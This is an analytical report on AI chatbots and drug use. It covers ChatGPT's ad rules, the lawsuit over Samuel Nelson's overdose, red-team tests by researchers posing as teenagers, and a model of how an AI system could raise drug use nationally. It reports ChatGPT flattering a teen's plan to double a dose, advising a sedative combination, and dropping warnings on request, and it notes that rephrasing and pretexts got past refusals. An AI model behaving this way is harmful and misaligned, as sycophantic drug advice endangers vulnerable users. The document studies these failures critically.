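The rules cover both the ad and the page it links to, so a food-delivery ad is not allowed to link to alcohol delivery. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* separately bar illegal and regulated drugs, including cannabis, from product listings in ChatGPT's shopping features. Supplements are therefore the main way anything resembling the products discussed here could still appear. OpenAI says the permitted categories may expand.

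OpenAI also does not show ads to accounts whose users say they are under 18 or that it predicts may belong to minors. A teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult could still see ads. The company's policies also keep ads out of conversations that reveal loneliness, grief, serious financial hardship, significant mental distress or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and out of requests for instructions on smoking, vaping or drinking. If the software reliably recognises such conversations, these rules protect many of the people from whom a sales-driven system would profit most.

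OpenAI has loosened its rule on ads in conversations about health. In January it promised to keep ads away from health altogether. In April it stopped blocking ads in medical-advice conversations by default, and the November version of the rule excludes only "sensitive" health conditions affecting the user or someone close to them. Someone who asks which magnesium tablets help with sleep could now plausibly see an ad for a supplement.

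Health ads appear to be fairly common in ChatGPT. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried there, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The comparison is weak because, as the article notes, SE Ranking used different prompts for each service, collected the data 23 days apart, and found only 91 healthcare ads in AI Mode. The ChatGPT figure covers only commercial prompts and does not show that any ad broke the rules.

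OpenAI reviews ads mostly with automated systems, passes some decisions to people, and concedes that no review system is perfect. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's rules did not keep out every ad for a forbidden product. OpenAI is also working with two advertising-measurement firms, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026), but the firms' evaluations are meant to show advertisers where their ads appear. They would not show whether an ad had persuaded a vulnerable user to buy something harmful.

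### How practice differs from the experiment

An ordinary ChatGPT ad most resembles the placement conditions, in which sponsored books did only slightly better than chance. It should be even easier to ignore, because it is labelled and sits below the answer, while the experiment mixed unlabelled sponsored books with the other results. This holds only if advertising doesn't influence the answers, and the public largely has to take OpenAI's word for that. Outsiders can't see the instructions behind an answer, and the experiment's subtle chatbot showed how hard it is to spot bias from the conversation alone.

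Sponsored Agents are closer to labelled persuasion, with some important differences. Users choose to talk to a seller, so they have more reason to be wary than someone asking a seemingly neutral assistant. The agent also represents one business, whereas the experimental chatbots gained much of their apparent advantage by describing competing books badly. OpenAI's ad policies forbid misleading claims but set no specific limit on how hard an agent may push a product or which drawbacks it may leave out.

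In another respect, Sponsored Agents might go further than the book experiment, because a shopper can keep adding products while participants could choose only one book. Digiday describes agents moving from a customer's first enquiry to related purchases, so the customer buys more. The extra purchases would be new demand, though from someone who was already shopping. OpenAI has reported only "promising results" from early tests, without sales figures, and several advertisers told Digiday that ChatGPT ads in general were promising but unproven.

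OpenAI's rules cover advertising on its own service, but anyone can download DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3 235B. The maker of a companion app could run either model on its own computers with whatever sales instructions it liked. With each model, about 64% of people in the persuasion condition chose a sponsored book.

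## The death of Samuel Nelson and chatbots' advice on drugs

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student from California, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025, after asking ChatGPT about drugs for 18 months. The chatbot refused to help him at first, but later helped him plan his drug use and praised his plans. On the night he died, it warned him that a combination was dangerous and then suggested an amount to take. His parents are suing OpenAI, and no court has decided the case. Nelson raised the subject of drugs himself, so his story bears more on how a chatbot can sustain or escalate drug use than on how it might start it. Chatbots can also help reduce drug use, and those designed to help people quit have had some success.

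### Eighteen months of conversations

Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, which described them in *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). In November 2023, aged 18, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, would get him high without an overdose. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. Nelson replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page.

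ChatGPT was still refusing such questions in April 2024, according to *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (PPC Land, 2026), a trade publication's account of the family's 57-page complaint. The family dates the change to the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Three weeks later, ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user for later conversations, recorded that Nelson had a drug problem.

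In the later conversations ChatGPT still gave warnings, but it often dropped them. In February 2025 Nelson asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax, a prescription sedative, with cannabis. ChatGPT said he could not. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it advised him on how to combine them. A different answer was not absurd, since a smaller amount is usually less dangerous, but the new wording revealed nothing about Nelson except that he was willing to rephrase the question. This looks like failed harm reduction rather than persuasion, because the combination was his idea.

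Nelson also worked to get such answers. He often presented his questions as theoretical. Once, he demanded numbers about a lethal combination and told the chatbot not to dodge the question.

ChatGPT encouraged Nelson's drug use most clearly in conversations about cough syrup, which causes hallucinations in large amounts. It recommended a larger amount for a stronger effect and suggested music to go with it. Hours into one of these conversations, Nelson wrote that he might double the amount next time. ChatGPT called this smart and praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Approving a user's own plan is sycophancy, but recommending a larger amount is also persuasion toward heavier use, whether or not anyone intended it.

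On 17 May 2025 a friend used Nelson's account to report that he had taken an enormous quantity of Xanax. ChatGPT replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. Over the next ten hours more questions came from Nelson's account, and ChatGPT's answers became less cautious. It kept warning about the amounts, but it also advised him on how to get a stronger effect from each tablet and told him that Xanax could relieve nausea caused by kratom.

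Nelson then seems to have mixed the two drugs. He asked ChatGPT whether the mixture could blur his vision, and told it to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but said that what he felt was normal and would probably wear off. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he could not have answered without discussing the dangers, and that the worry was justified. Nelson recovered that time. This exchange fits the definition of sycophancy best of all those reported, because he asked for reassurance and got it instead of the information he most needed.

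### The last conversation

Shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would help with the nausea. Both drugs slow the central nervous system, which can stop a person's breathing if it goes too far. According to SFGATE, ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not had another depressant, such as alcohol. It then listed a dose of Xanax among his best next steps and offered to suggest more remedies if he still felt sick an hour later. His mother found him dead early that afternoon. The toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom.

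The family and their lawyers describe this exchange more harshly than the log supports. In *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the family, a lawyer claims that ChatGPT did not give even the most basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. Turner-Scott later testified that it had told her son the mixture was safe. But according to PPC Land, the complaint quotes ChatGPT writing earlier in the same conversation that mixing such sedatives is "how people stop breathing". The press release also says that ChatGPT recommended an amount unprompted. This is partly right, because Nelson brought up Xanax but asked only whether it would work, not how much to take.

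The advice was bad despite the warning. Smolin would never recommend any amount of a second depressant to someone who had taken kratom. ChatGPT also left a nauseated teenager to notice, after midnight, that the advice did not apply to him if he had been drinking, whereas a nurse on a telephone line would have asked whether he had. The reply is better described as bad information and failed harm reduction than as persuasion, but it could still have influenced him by recommending something he was unsure about.

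It is harder to say whether ChatGPT's advice caused his death. Nelson had alcohol in his blood, so he did not keep to the condition ChatGPT had set. He may also have taken 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom, which he had asked about at the start of the conversation. If ChatGPT had told him not to take any Xanax, he might have gone to sleep without it, or he might equally have taken it anyway, as he had many times before.

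### What the family blames, and how OpenAI answers

Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. In the complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, they argue that ChatGPT gradually became a "validator" of harmful behaviour. Their nine legal claims include defective design, failure to warn, and practising medicine without a licence.

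In the complaint, Nelson's family blames several features of GPT-4o. The chatbot allegedly used information stored in its memory about Nelson's drug problem to tailor its drug advice, when it could have used that information to refer him to a professional. They say its friendly manner made the advice seem to come from someone who cared about him, and that it gave way to even mild objections. The family also alleges that it considered too little of the earlier conversation, so it lost track of old warnings, and that OpenAI designed it to prolong conversations. They say Altman cut months of planned safety testing to about a week to release the model a day before an announcement by Google.

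The family objects to OpenAI's written guidelines, which allegedly told the model to "inform, not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to try to change anyone's mind. Such a rule has an obvious purpose in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But a friend who learned that Nelson was mixing sedatives would have tried to talk him out of it, and an honest attempt would have been rational persuasion. The chatbot also broke the rule when it praised his plan to take more cough syrup. If the guidelines discouraged it from arguing against drugs while its tendency to please users led it to approve of them, it would have mostly encouraged drug use.

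The family's account of GPT-4o relies on a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Over the same months, Nelson was asking more often, learning which phrasings worked, and accumulating past conversations that shaped later replies. The new model may have been the main cause of the change, but the sequence alone can't prove it. If OpenAI has kept both versions, experts could send his questions to each many times, with and without his stored history, and count each version's refusals.

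Nelson's most dangerous reported conversations took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update in April, so that update cannot explain them. The version OpenAI restored evidently also had serious faults.

Nelson sent ChatGPT a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 and about 1,400 a month shortly before he died. His family attributes this increase to a design meant to keep him talking. His mother told SFGATE that he thought of ChatGPT as his best friend, and during one cough-syrup session he wrote that he had got stuck in a loop of asking it things. But he also used it for homework, computer problems and arguments with friends, and people may write more as their lives get worse. Unlike the maker of the imagined companion app, OpenAI earned no commission on what he took, so any commercial motive that played a part was to keep him using ChatGPT.

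OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. Asianet Newsable's *'ChatGPT Said It Was Safe'* reports that the company also said the model Nelson used is no longer available and that it has changed its safety systems. When SFGATE first reported the death, OpenAI replied that its models are designed to refuse or safely handle harmful requests and to encourage people to seek real-world help. It had acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, which is consistent with ChatGPT's answers becoming less cautious over ten hours on 17 May. In other lawsuits, OpenAI has argued that product liability law does not cover ChatGPT, and that a user who killed himself had misused it.

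### The case in court and in Congress

Turner-Scott told her story in Washington on 17 September 2026, at a hearing convened by Representative Pramila Jayapal. NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* explains that this was a "shadow hearing", a public session organised by Democrats and not a formal proceeding of Congress. Turner-Scott said she had read more than 700 chat logs and that her son consistently wanted to stay safe. His first question supports this. She also said that ChatGPT always told him he would be all right, but the refusals and warnings in the published excerpts contradict that.

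The lawsuit was still undecided at the time of the hearing. California had already combined several other suits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. Vincent Joralemon, who directs a health-law centre at Berkeley, told SFGATE in January that nobody had yet won a clear victory against an AI company for harming a customer, but that courts were increasingly willing to let such claims go ahead.

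Another suit followed in October 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital. If his account is accurate, his case resembles Nelson's, since he too seems to have asked the chatbot for advice and received approval as well.

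None of this shows that ChatGPT got Nelson to start taking drugs. SFGATE describes a student who was using them heavily to cope with anxiety and depression. The complaint's closest allegation is that, in early May 2025, ChatGPT gave him plans for reducing his tolerance to kratom and recommended another addictive depressant to ease the withdrawal. If that drug was new to him, the chatbot was introducing him to another drug while apparently trying to help him cut down.

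### Why a chatbot should sometimes answer

The best argument for letting chatbots discuss drug safety is that refusing can leave users no safer. When Nelson asked ChatGPT in 2023 how to avoid an overdose, it refused, and he left without any facts that could have helped him. Others in his position may ask a friend who knows less than they do, or search a forum where users boast about how much they can take. Many people also hide their drug use from doctors and relatives. Nelson's mother knew that he used ChatGPT, but did not know the extent of his conversations about drugs.

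The conversation of 17 May is another reason for chatbots to answer questions about drugs. A friend described an overdose and learned within seconds that it was an emergency. A chatbot that refused to discuss drugs might have sent the same curt message that Nelson received in 2023.

Nelson's family wants the court to order that the chatbot always refuse questions about illicit drugs and automatically end conversations during a medical crisis. Ending the conversation would be dangerous unless the last message told the user to call for help, and even then the user might have questions while waiting for an ambulance. A rule about illicit drugs might not have covered much of what killed Nelson, since alcohol is legal, kratom is widely sold and Xanax is commonly prescribed.

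The argument for answering fails if the answers are wrong, and there were good reasons to doubt the answers Nelson received. The version he used scored 32% on "realistic" conversations and 0% on "hard" ones in OpenAI's own health evaluation, cited by SFGATE. The scores measure how well answers met a list of criteria, so 32% does not mean that 68% of the realistic answers were dangerous. A newer model still scored below 70% on the realistic set in August 2025. The complaint also cites a test of OpenAI's system that produced 960 responses based on 60 cases written by clinicians. In that test, the system missed a high-risk emergency in more than half of the acute cases.

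Rob Eleveld, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE that general chatbots had "zero chance" of ever being safe for such questions, because companies train them on everything on the internet, including a great deal that is false. He would allow licensed health products that use only vetted information. That is a sensible standard for a medical product, but "zero chance" goes further than the evidence. The scores rose between versions, and the chatbots' safety should be judged against what people would do otherwise. Nobody appears to have measured whether people who get a refusal come to more or less harm than people who get a careful answer.

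### Where advice becomes encouragement

Harm reduction avoids scolding because people who feel judged stop asking for advice. In *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*, written for a magazine about psychedelics, Virdi argues that ChatGPT copied this non-judgmental tone without the accountability that comes with it. A drug service worker who speaks gently to a client can also notice when the client is slurring his words, and will have to face him or his family the following week.

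Whether an answer is harm reduction should therefore be judged by what would change if the user followed it, not by its tone. Telling someone not to add a second sedative lowers the risk from drugs he has already taken, while telling him how to get more from a drug increases its effect on him, however kindly the chatbot puts it. ChatGPT blurred this difference when it used the phrase "harm reduction" to praise a plan to take twice as much.

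Some chatbot answers are hard to classify as either harm reduction or encouragement. Even a playlist could count as harm reduction, because calm surroundings can make a frightening drug experience safer. Advice on limiting side effects is useful to someone who has already taken a drug, but it may remove the last reason for hesitating in someone who has not, and a chatbot often can't tell whether the user has taken it.

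In Nelson's case, the chatbot's memory held a record of a severe drug problem, and its stored history was full. A careful adviser with that information would have become more cautious over time and tried more than once to get him into treatment. The chatbot's access to this information also limits how much weight his choices should be given. He asked the questions and wanted the answers, so his acts were voluntary in the sense used here. But he lacked adequate information when the chatbot agreed to leave out the dangers. Although he had asked for that omission himself, he could have done so without understanding the harm it might lead to.

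### Researchers posing as teenagers

One case cannot show how often chatbots give such advice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to find out for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders, and alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT gave the supposed teenager who wanted to get drunk a plan, and later a party schedule that combined alcohol with illegal drugs. When ChatGPT refused a question, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming it was for a presentation or a friend, much as Nelson did by asking theoretical questions.

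The group also sent 60 harmful prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. That figure covers all three subjects, not just drugs. It also depends heavily on which 60 prompts the researchers chose, and 20 responses to one prompt are much less informative than single responses to 20 different prompts. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations. The group's head, Imran Ahmed, a committed critic of OpenAI, told SFGATE that ChatGPT's last replies to Nelson were "insane".

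A later study produced similar complaints. In September 2026, CBS News covered it under a headline about ChatGPT giving alarming advice on alcohol and drugs to researchers posing as teenagers. The finding suggests that the problem outlasted the model Nelson used, but the headline doesn't show how often it happens.

Tests like these measure what a teenager could obtain by asking, but not how many teenagers ask, how many believe the answer, or how many then drink more than they would have. The number who could ask is certainly large, since most Americans aged 13 to 17 in a poll cited by SFGATE said they used AI chatbots, and 28% said they did so every day. Researchers could learn more by putting the same questions to a search engine and a popular forum, because a chatbot adds to the danger only if its answers are worse, easier to get or more convincing than those already available.

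### Chatbots that help people quit

*Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population to Quit Smoking* (Olano-Espinosa et al., 2022) reports a trial in Madrid that came close to the experiment on smokers suggested earlier. Researchers randomly assigned 513 smokers at public health centres to either a chatbot or the usual help from doctors and nurses. Six months later, tests confirmed that 26.0% of the chatbot group and 18.8% of the other group had stopped smoking. The odds ratio was 1.52 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.31), which is on the border of statistical significance. Fewer than half of the participants completed the follow-up, and the researchers counted the rest as still smoking.

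Prochaska and colleagues (2021) tested Woebot, a therapy chatbot, in *A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent for reducing substance misuse during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They assigned 180 adults with problematic alcohol or drug use to eight weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. The number of times participants had used alcohol or drugs in the past month fell by 9.1 in the chatbot group and 3.3 in the waiting-list group. Participants reported their own use, and those on the waiting list knew they weren't getting treatment, so the true difference may be smaller.

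Both chatbots worked in favourable conditions, because their users had asked for help and their designers had built them around established treatments. Nelson sometimes wanted to cut down too, but ChatGPT had no treatment plan to follow. It responded to whatever he wanted at the time, so in early May it offered him a way to taper off kratom, and later that month it helped him plan a stronger cough-syrup session.

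## From one conversation to a whole population

A chatbot that led only a tiny share of its users to take drugs could still create many drug users in a large country. The argument that an AI system could raise drug use nationally rests on five premises, some much better supported than others. Chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people, and they can get people to do easy things for causes they already support. But no one has measured how much a chatbot changes a person's chance of starting a drug. A simple calculation can give anywhere from 10 to 90,000 new regular users, depending largely on the size of that effect. Sceptics about mass persuasion have good evidence from elections. Those who fear it point to long, trusting relationships with AI, whose effects researchers have barely tested.

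### Reaching people and changing what they want

Suppose that someone who controls a popular AI system, or the system itself, aims to raise drug use across a country. To succeed, five things have to be true:

1. The system reaches many people.
2. It changes what some of them want.
3. Some of those people act on the change.
4. They keep taking the drug.
5. Countermeasures fail to stop this in time.

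Each premise can be partly true, so a weak one would reduce the harm without necessarily preventing it.

The number of people who use chatbots supports the first premise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its designers optimised it for long conversations, and an in-house study found that it averaged 23 exchanges per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

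But people who ask a chatbot for recipes have not agreed to hear arguments for taking a stimulant. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning, but concludes that chatbots did not pose a substantial threat to democracy at the time because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a persuasive one. That obstacle is serious for an outsider but much smaller for a company whose app people already use every day.

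The best evidence for the second premise is that chatbots change the political opinions of many kinds of people, not just the unusually gullible. When Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants by demographic, political and psychological traits, the AI was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups. Greater prior knowledge of an issue narrowed the AI's lead only from 7.0 points to 5.4.

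Agreeing with a policy is still very different from wanting a drug. A chatbot may also struggle to convince people that a dangerous drug is safe, if false claims are harder to argue for. Simon and Altay (2025), whose essay *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, cite an experiment in which a chatbot greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones. However, Simon and Altay acknowledge that chatbots can cherry-pick facts to support dubious positions. People can also want a drug that they know is dangerous. The second premise is therefore well supported for opinions, but there is very little evidence that it holds for desires.

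### From wanting to a habit

The petition experiments described earlier, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), are the best evidence that people act on what a chatbot tells them. The effect on signing was 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 16.2 to 23.7 points across the eight strategies in the second. Because the strategies differed so little, the researchers suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour may be getting people to engage with the chatbot at all.

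The chatbots mostly changed the behaviour of people who already supported the cause, even though the opinions they changed were mostly those of people who did not. If drug use followed the same pattern, a chatbot would be more likely to get people to use a drug if they were already curious about it than if they disapproved of it. That would leave fewer people to influence, but they might find the drug more easily.

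The chatbots had little effect on a slightly more tedious task, in which participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The chatbots increased the number of clicks by an average of only 2.3, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test behaviour with higher stakes, such as vaccination or dieting.

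As for the fourth premise, dependence can keep people taking a drug without further persuasion. A chatbot can also return to a subject as often as doing so serves its objective. Burtell and Woodside compare a doctor, who may not see a patient for months after encouraging them to exercise, with an AI that can check in whenever a reminder would work best.

Many people who try a drug do not continue, and repeating a message does not necessarily strengthen it. Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Aggarwal and others that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. A companion app might have more effect because, unlike an advertisement, it can answer questions and use details from earlier conversations, but no one has run an experiment of similar length with one.

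### Whether anyone would stop it

Burtell and Woodside consider banning persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, training them to be truthful, and using the law against those responsible. They conclude that none of these would be completely effective. A company's own safeguards may also fail. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that a leading model tried to persuade a user toward a harmful end when asked, and that people may be able to bypass existing safeguards.

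An imperfect countermeasure can still defeat a plan that needs thousands of people to make a risky choice and keep making it. Even a brief warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants, in which a general warning about AI persuasion made people less susceptible to it. But Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan write in *Can AI persuade us?* that people who recognise AI-generated content don't necessarily resist it, because they may still trust fluent, confident writing.

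The fifth premise seems most plausible if nobody regards the campaign as an attack. Public authorities would probably act against a system openly trying to spread addiction. A company selling a legal product could continue much longer, as Purdue did with OxyContin.

### A formula and two invented cases

A simple formula combines most of these premises:

new regular users = people reached × share with access to the drug × change in the chance of starting × share who continue

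The change in the chance of starting has to apply only to people who can get the drug, or the formula would count the difficulty of access twice.

The table applies the formula to a country with 100 million adults. Every number is invented for illustration, and neither case is a forecast.

| Factor | Cautious case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5 million | 50 million |
| Share with access to the drug | 20% | 60% |
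| Change in the chance of starting | 0.01 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Share who continue | 10% | 30% |
| New regular users | 10 | 90,000 |

In the cautious case, one million of the people reached have access, 100 of them start because of the system, and 10 continue. In the severe case, 30 million have access, 300,000 start and 90,000 continue. That is less than one adult in 1,000, but it would be a public health disaster if the drug were often fatal.

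The chance of starting accounts for more of the gap between the two cases than any other factor. Using the cautious value for access alone, or for continuing alone, would reduce the severe case's total from 90,000 to 30,000. Changing only reach would reduce it to 9,000, and changing only the chance of starting would reduce it to 900.

This result depends on the ranges in the table, but there is good reason to make the range for the change in the chance of starting the widest, because no one has measured that change for any chatbot and any dangerous drug. By contrast, a company knows how many users it has, and surveys can estimate how many people could get a drug and how many continue after trying it. The change in the chance of starting could be zero, or even negative if the messages put people off. The American anti-drug campaign may also have had the opposite of its intended effect on some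 teenagers, making them more likely to use marijuana.

Very small effects would be hard to measure even if ethics allowed the experiment. Suppose 1% of people would start using a drug anyway. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 2,400 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 2%, and about 16 million in each to detect a rise to 1.01%.

### What could make the total larger

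The formula leaves out the friends to whom new users may introduce the drug. If each new regular user leads to an average of 0.2 more, and each of those does the same, the final total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 times the original number. With an average of 0.5, the final total is twice the original number. With an average of 1 or more, the habit would keep spreading until few willing people were left, even if the system had stopped promoting it.

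An AI system could also make a habit look more common than it is. Burtell and Woodside warn that automated accounts could cheaply create a false impression of what most people think, and people tend to conform to those around them. The effect would probably be strongest for a drug that people rarely see others take, because they would have little experience to check the impression against.

Because of dependence, a small number of new users each year can add up to a large total. If 1,000 people start using a drug each year and a tenth of regular users quit each year, the number of users will level off at 10,000.

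Putting population averages into the formula can give a badly wrong answer when a small group is vulnerable. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot reaches one million people, of whom 20,000 are vulnerable. Among the vulnerable, 80% have access to the drug, the chatbot raises the chance of starting by 5 percentage points, and half of those who start continue. The chatbot creates 400 new regular users. It has no effect on the other 980,000, of whom 20% have access and 10% would continue if they started. Using averages for all one million people, the formula gives only about 23 new regular users, because the averages ignore that the people the chatbot influences are also the most likely to have access and to continue. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out receptive users even when only 2% of users were receptive.

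Millions of people may also use the same system, so a change to a popular chatbot can affect all its users in the same week. A thousand dishonest salespeople, by contrast, will have different habits and make different mistakes. Burtell and Woodside worry that people's beliefs could become highly correlated with those of the machines they talk to. But a single system is also easier to correct. Although OpenAI's flattering update had already reached a huge audience, the company was able to withdraw it within days.

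### What could make it smaller

Many people would ignore the messages, and others would lose interest before they had a chance to act. If the effect of a conversation halved every month, a sixteenth would remain after four months. Someone who first met a dealer at that point would be almost as unlikely to buy as before the conversation. Regular conversations might keep the effect from fading, but only among people who kept using the app.

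People also hear from others who disagree with the chatbot. A sister may notice that her brother is sleeping badly, a doctor may ask what he has been taking, and he may learn from another chatbot about risks the first one left out. These competing influences would help isolated people least, especially those for whom a companion app has replaced friends and family.

Price and law may matter more than anything a chatbot writes. Simon and Altay point out that campaigns urging people to eat better or quit smoking have little impact compared with making healthy food cheaper or cigarettes more expensive. A tax or a police operation could therefore offset a great deal of persuasion. However, healthy eating and quitting smoking take effort, while many drugs are pleasant at first, so promoting a drug may work better than promoting healthier habits.

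Health data could reveal the problem, depending on how many people already use the drug. If 50,000 people used it regularly, the 90,000 added in the severe case would almost triple that number, and hospitals might soon notice more overdoses. If five million already used it, the same increase would be less than 2%, which could pass for normal variation. Even a sharp rise would not identify the cause, because a new supplier or a fall in price could produce the same pattern. Deaths may also come years after first use, so many people might already be dependent by the time health officials noticed.

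### Harmful influence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over either their moral judgements or decisions that ought to reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually could not see what users did afterwards.

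| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Number per day if people had 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |

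Sharma and colleagues assumed the figure of 100 million, which they call conservative. They calculated the first and last daily totals themselves, and the other two follow from their percentages. All four depend on the assumption that other chatbots behave as Claude did. They also count conversations rather than people, so one troubled user could account for dozens.

A low rate can also add up for a single person. If each conversation had a 0.076% chance of severe potential for false beliefs, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one such conversation. The true share of these users who have one is probably much lower, because the problem was far more common in some kinds of conversation than in others. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health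 and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software.

These rates do not measure persuasion toward drugs, because none of the categories is specific to drug use and Claude was not trying to sell anything or push a harmful goal. In the conversations with potential for false beliefs, the most common problem was Claude agreeing with ideas the user already had. Users often sought that agreement and built on it. This is closer to ChatGPT's approval of Samuel Nelson's plans than to the companion app that brings up a stimulant unprompted. A system with a harmful objective might have a much higher rate.

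The measurements are also approximate. Another version of Claude rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. An initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and many users who acted on bad advice would not have returned to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated how many people came to harm.

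Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, as one would expect if training on ratings rewards manipulation. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers do not know why. The models may have changed, or different people may have started rating their conversations.

### The dispute over mass persuasion

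People who worry about AI persuasion disagree about how much it could change society. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) predicted that persuasion technology would improve gradually and that defences would improve too. He expected some damage to people's ability to reason together, but not a massive amount. Burtell and Woodside are more alarmed, arguing that public opinion could change very quickly because an AI could persuade millions of people directly, without relying on them to persuade each other. But they also note that AI might be a weak persuader because it lacks body language and first-hand experience, and because many people distrust new technology.

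The best argument for expecting large effects is that AIs can get more of people's time and trust than advertisers can. Advertisers get a few seconds of attention from people who know they are selling something, while a companion app can have an hour every evening. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful misaligned AI would differ from a salesman because its users would usually benefit from trusting it. The main question would then be whether they noticed the few occasions when it misled them. Someone whose chatbot had been right about his tax return, his rash and his broken boiler would have a sensible reason to believe what it said about a stimulant.

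The sceptics have more evidence from outside the laboratory. Simon and Altay cite a review by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections. The review's best estimate of campaigning's effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, and nine new experiments also averaged zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper without giving bad actors any new abilities.

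Simon has since replied to the newer chatbot experiments in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He accepts that chatbots can change minds but objects that researchers paid participants to talk to them. He expects people outside an experiment to avoid or discount a chatbot they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to get as many people to engage outside a paid survey. Simon's objection therefore remains reasonable, except perhaps for companion apps.

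Elections may also be a poor guide to drug use. They could understate how easily people would start taking drugs, because most voters have long-standing loyalties and rival campaigns can cancel each other out, while a teenager may have no firm opinion of a new drug and hear about it from only one source. They could also overstate it, because voting for a different candidate is free and carries no risk of arrest or overdose.

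The two sides also care about effects of different sizes. A campaign that changed the behaviour of 0.1% of 50 million people would seldom decide an election, and a political scientist might reasonably call it ineffective. But if the behaviour were taking a dangerous drug, the same campaign would lead 50,000 people to take it. The sceptics could be right that AI will not transform what a whole nation wants, and a chatbot could still seriously harm a small part of that nation.

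The answer depends largely on whether months of conversation with a trusted chatbot influence people as weakly as advertising does or as strongly as a close friend can. Researchers could study this safely with a companion app whose users had agreed to take part. For several months, the app could encourage a random half of them to take up birdwatching. Researchers could then count how many people in each half were birdwatching a year later.

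## Laws and company rules against manipulative AI

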